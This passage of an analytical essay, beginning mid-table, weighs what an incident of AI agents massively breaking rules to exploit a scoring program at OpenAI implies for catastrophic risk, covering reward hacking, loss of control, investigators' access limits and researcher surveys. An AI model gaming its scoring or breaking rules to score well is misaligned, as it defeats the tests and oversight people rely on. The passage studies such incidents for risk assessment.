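| Propensity | Agents will break rules on a large scale to do well on a test | That they want power, or that they would harm people to get it |
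| Deployment | Closed environments can fail at a leading company | That the same would happen in a power grid or a laboratory |

Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not operate on their own for long. That judgement now needs at least a qualification, because many agents together kept up a complex effort for days. The evidence of dangerous capabilities is also no longer confined to laboratory tests. But the incident doesn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

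The agents' motive matters for the larger danger. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. This is reward hacking, a familiar problem, on a much larger scale. An optimist can point out that developers might fix it by changing how they train and test models, but a pessimist can answer that an agent doesn't need to want power to do great harm if harm is the best way to get a high score. A comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, records that at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Finding out why it refused might be useful.

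The evidence is limited because the investigators spent only six days on site and concentrated on a single week. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did was partly unreliable. OpenAI also controlled access. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, but another commenter on LessWrong objected to the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

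How much the incident should change someone's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose it was twice as likely. Someone who started at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) would move to about 9.5% (2 to 19), and someone who started at 0.4% would move to about 0.8%. If agents that cheat on tests are just as likely in a safe world, neither person should change their estimate. The incident can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about how much more likely it was, as well as about the starting estimate.

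No large survey has measured how researchers reacted to the incident. The results AI Impacts published in September came from answers given 19 months before it. In a small survey of 103 researchers in early October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that an AI system that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The researchers were not asked for probabilities, so their answers cannot be compared with those from the earlier surveys. Some individuals have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

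Further incidents may be more informative than further surveys. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, to find out what drove the behaviour and how it arose from training. The estimate for propensity should fall if most cases have a cause that developers can remove, and rise if the behaviour returns in a new form after each fix.
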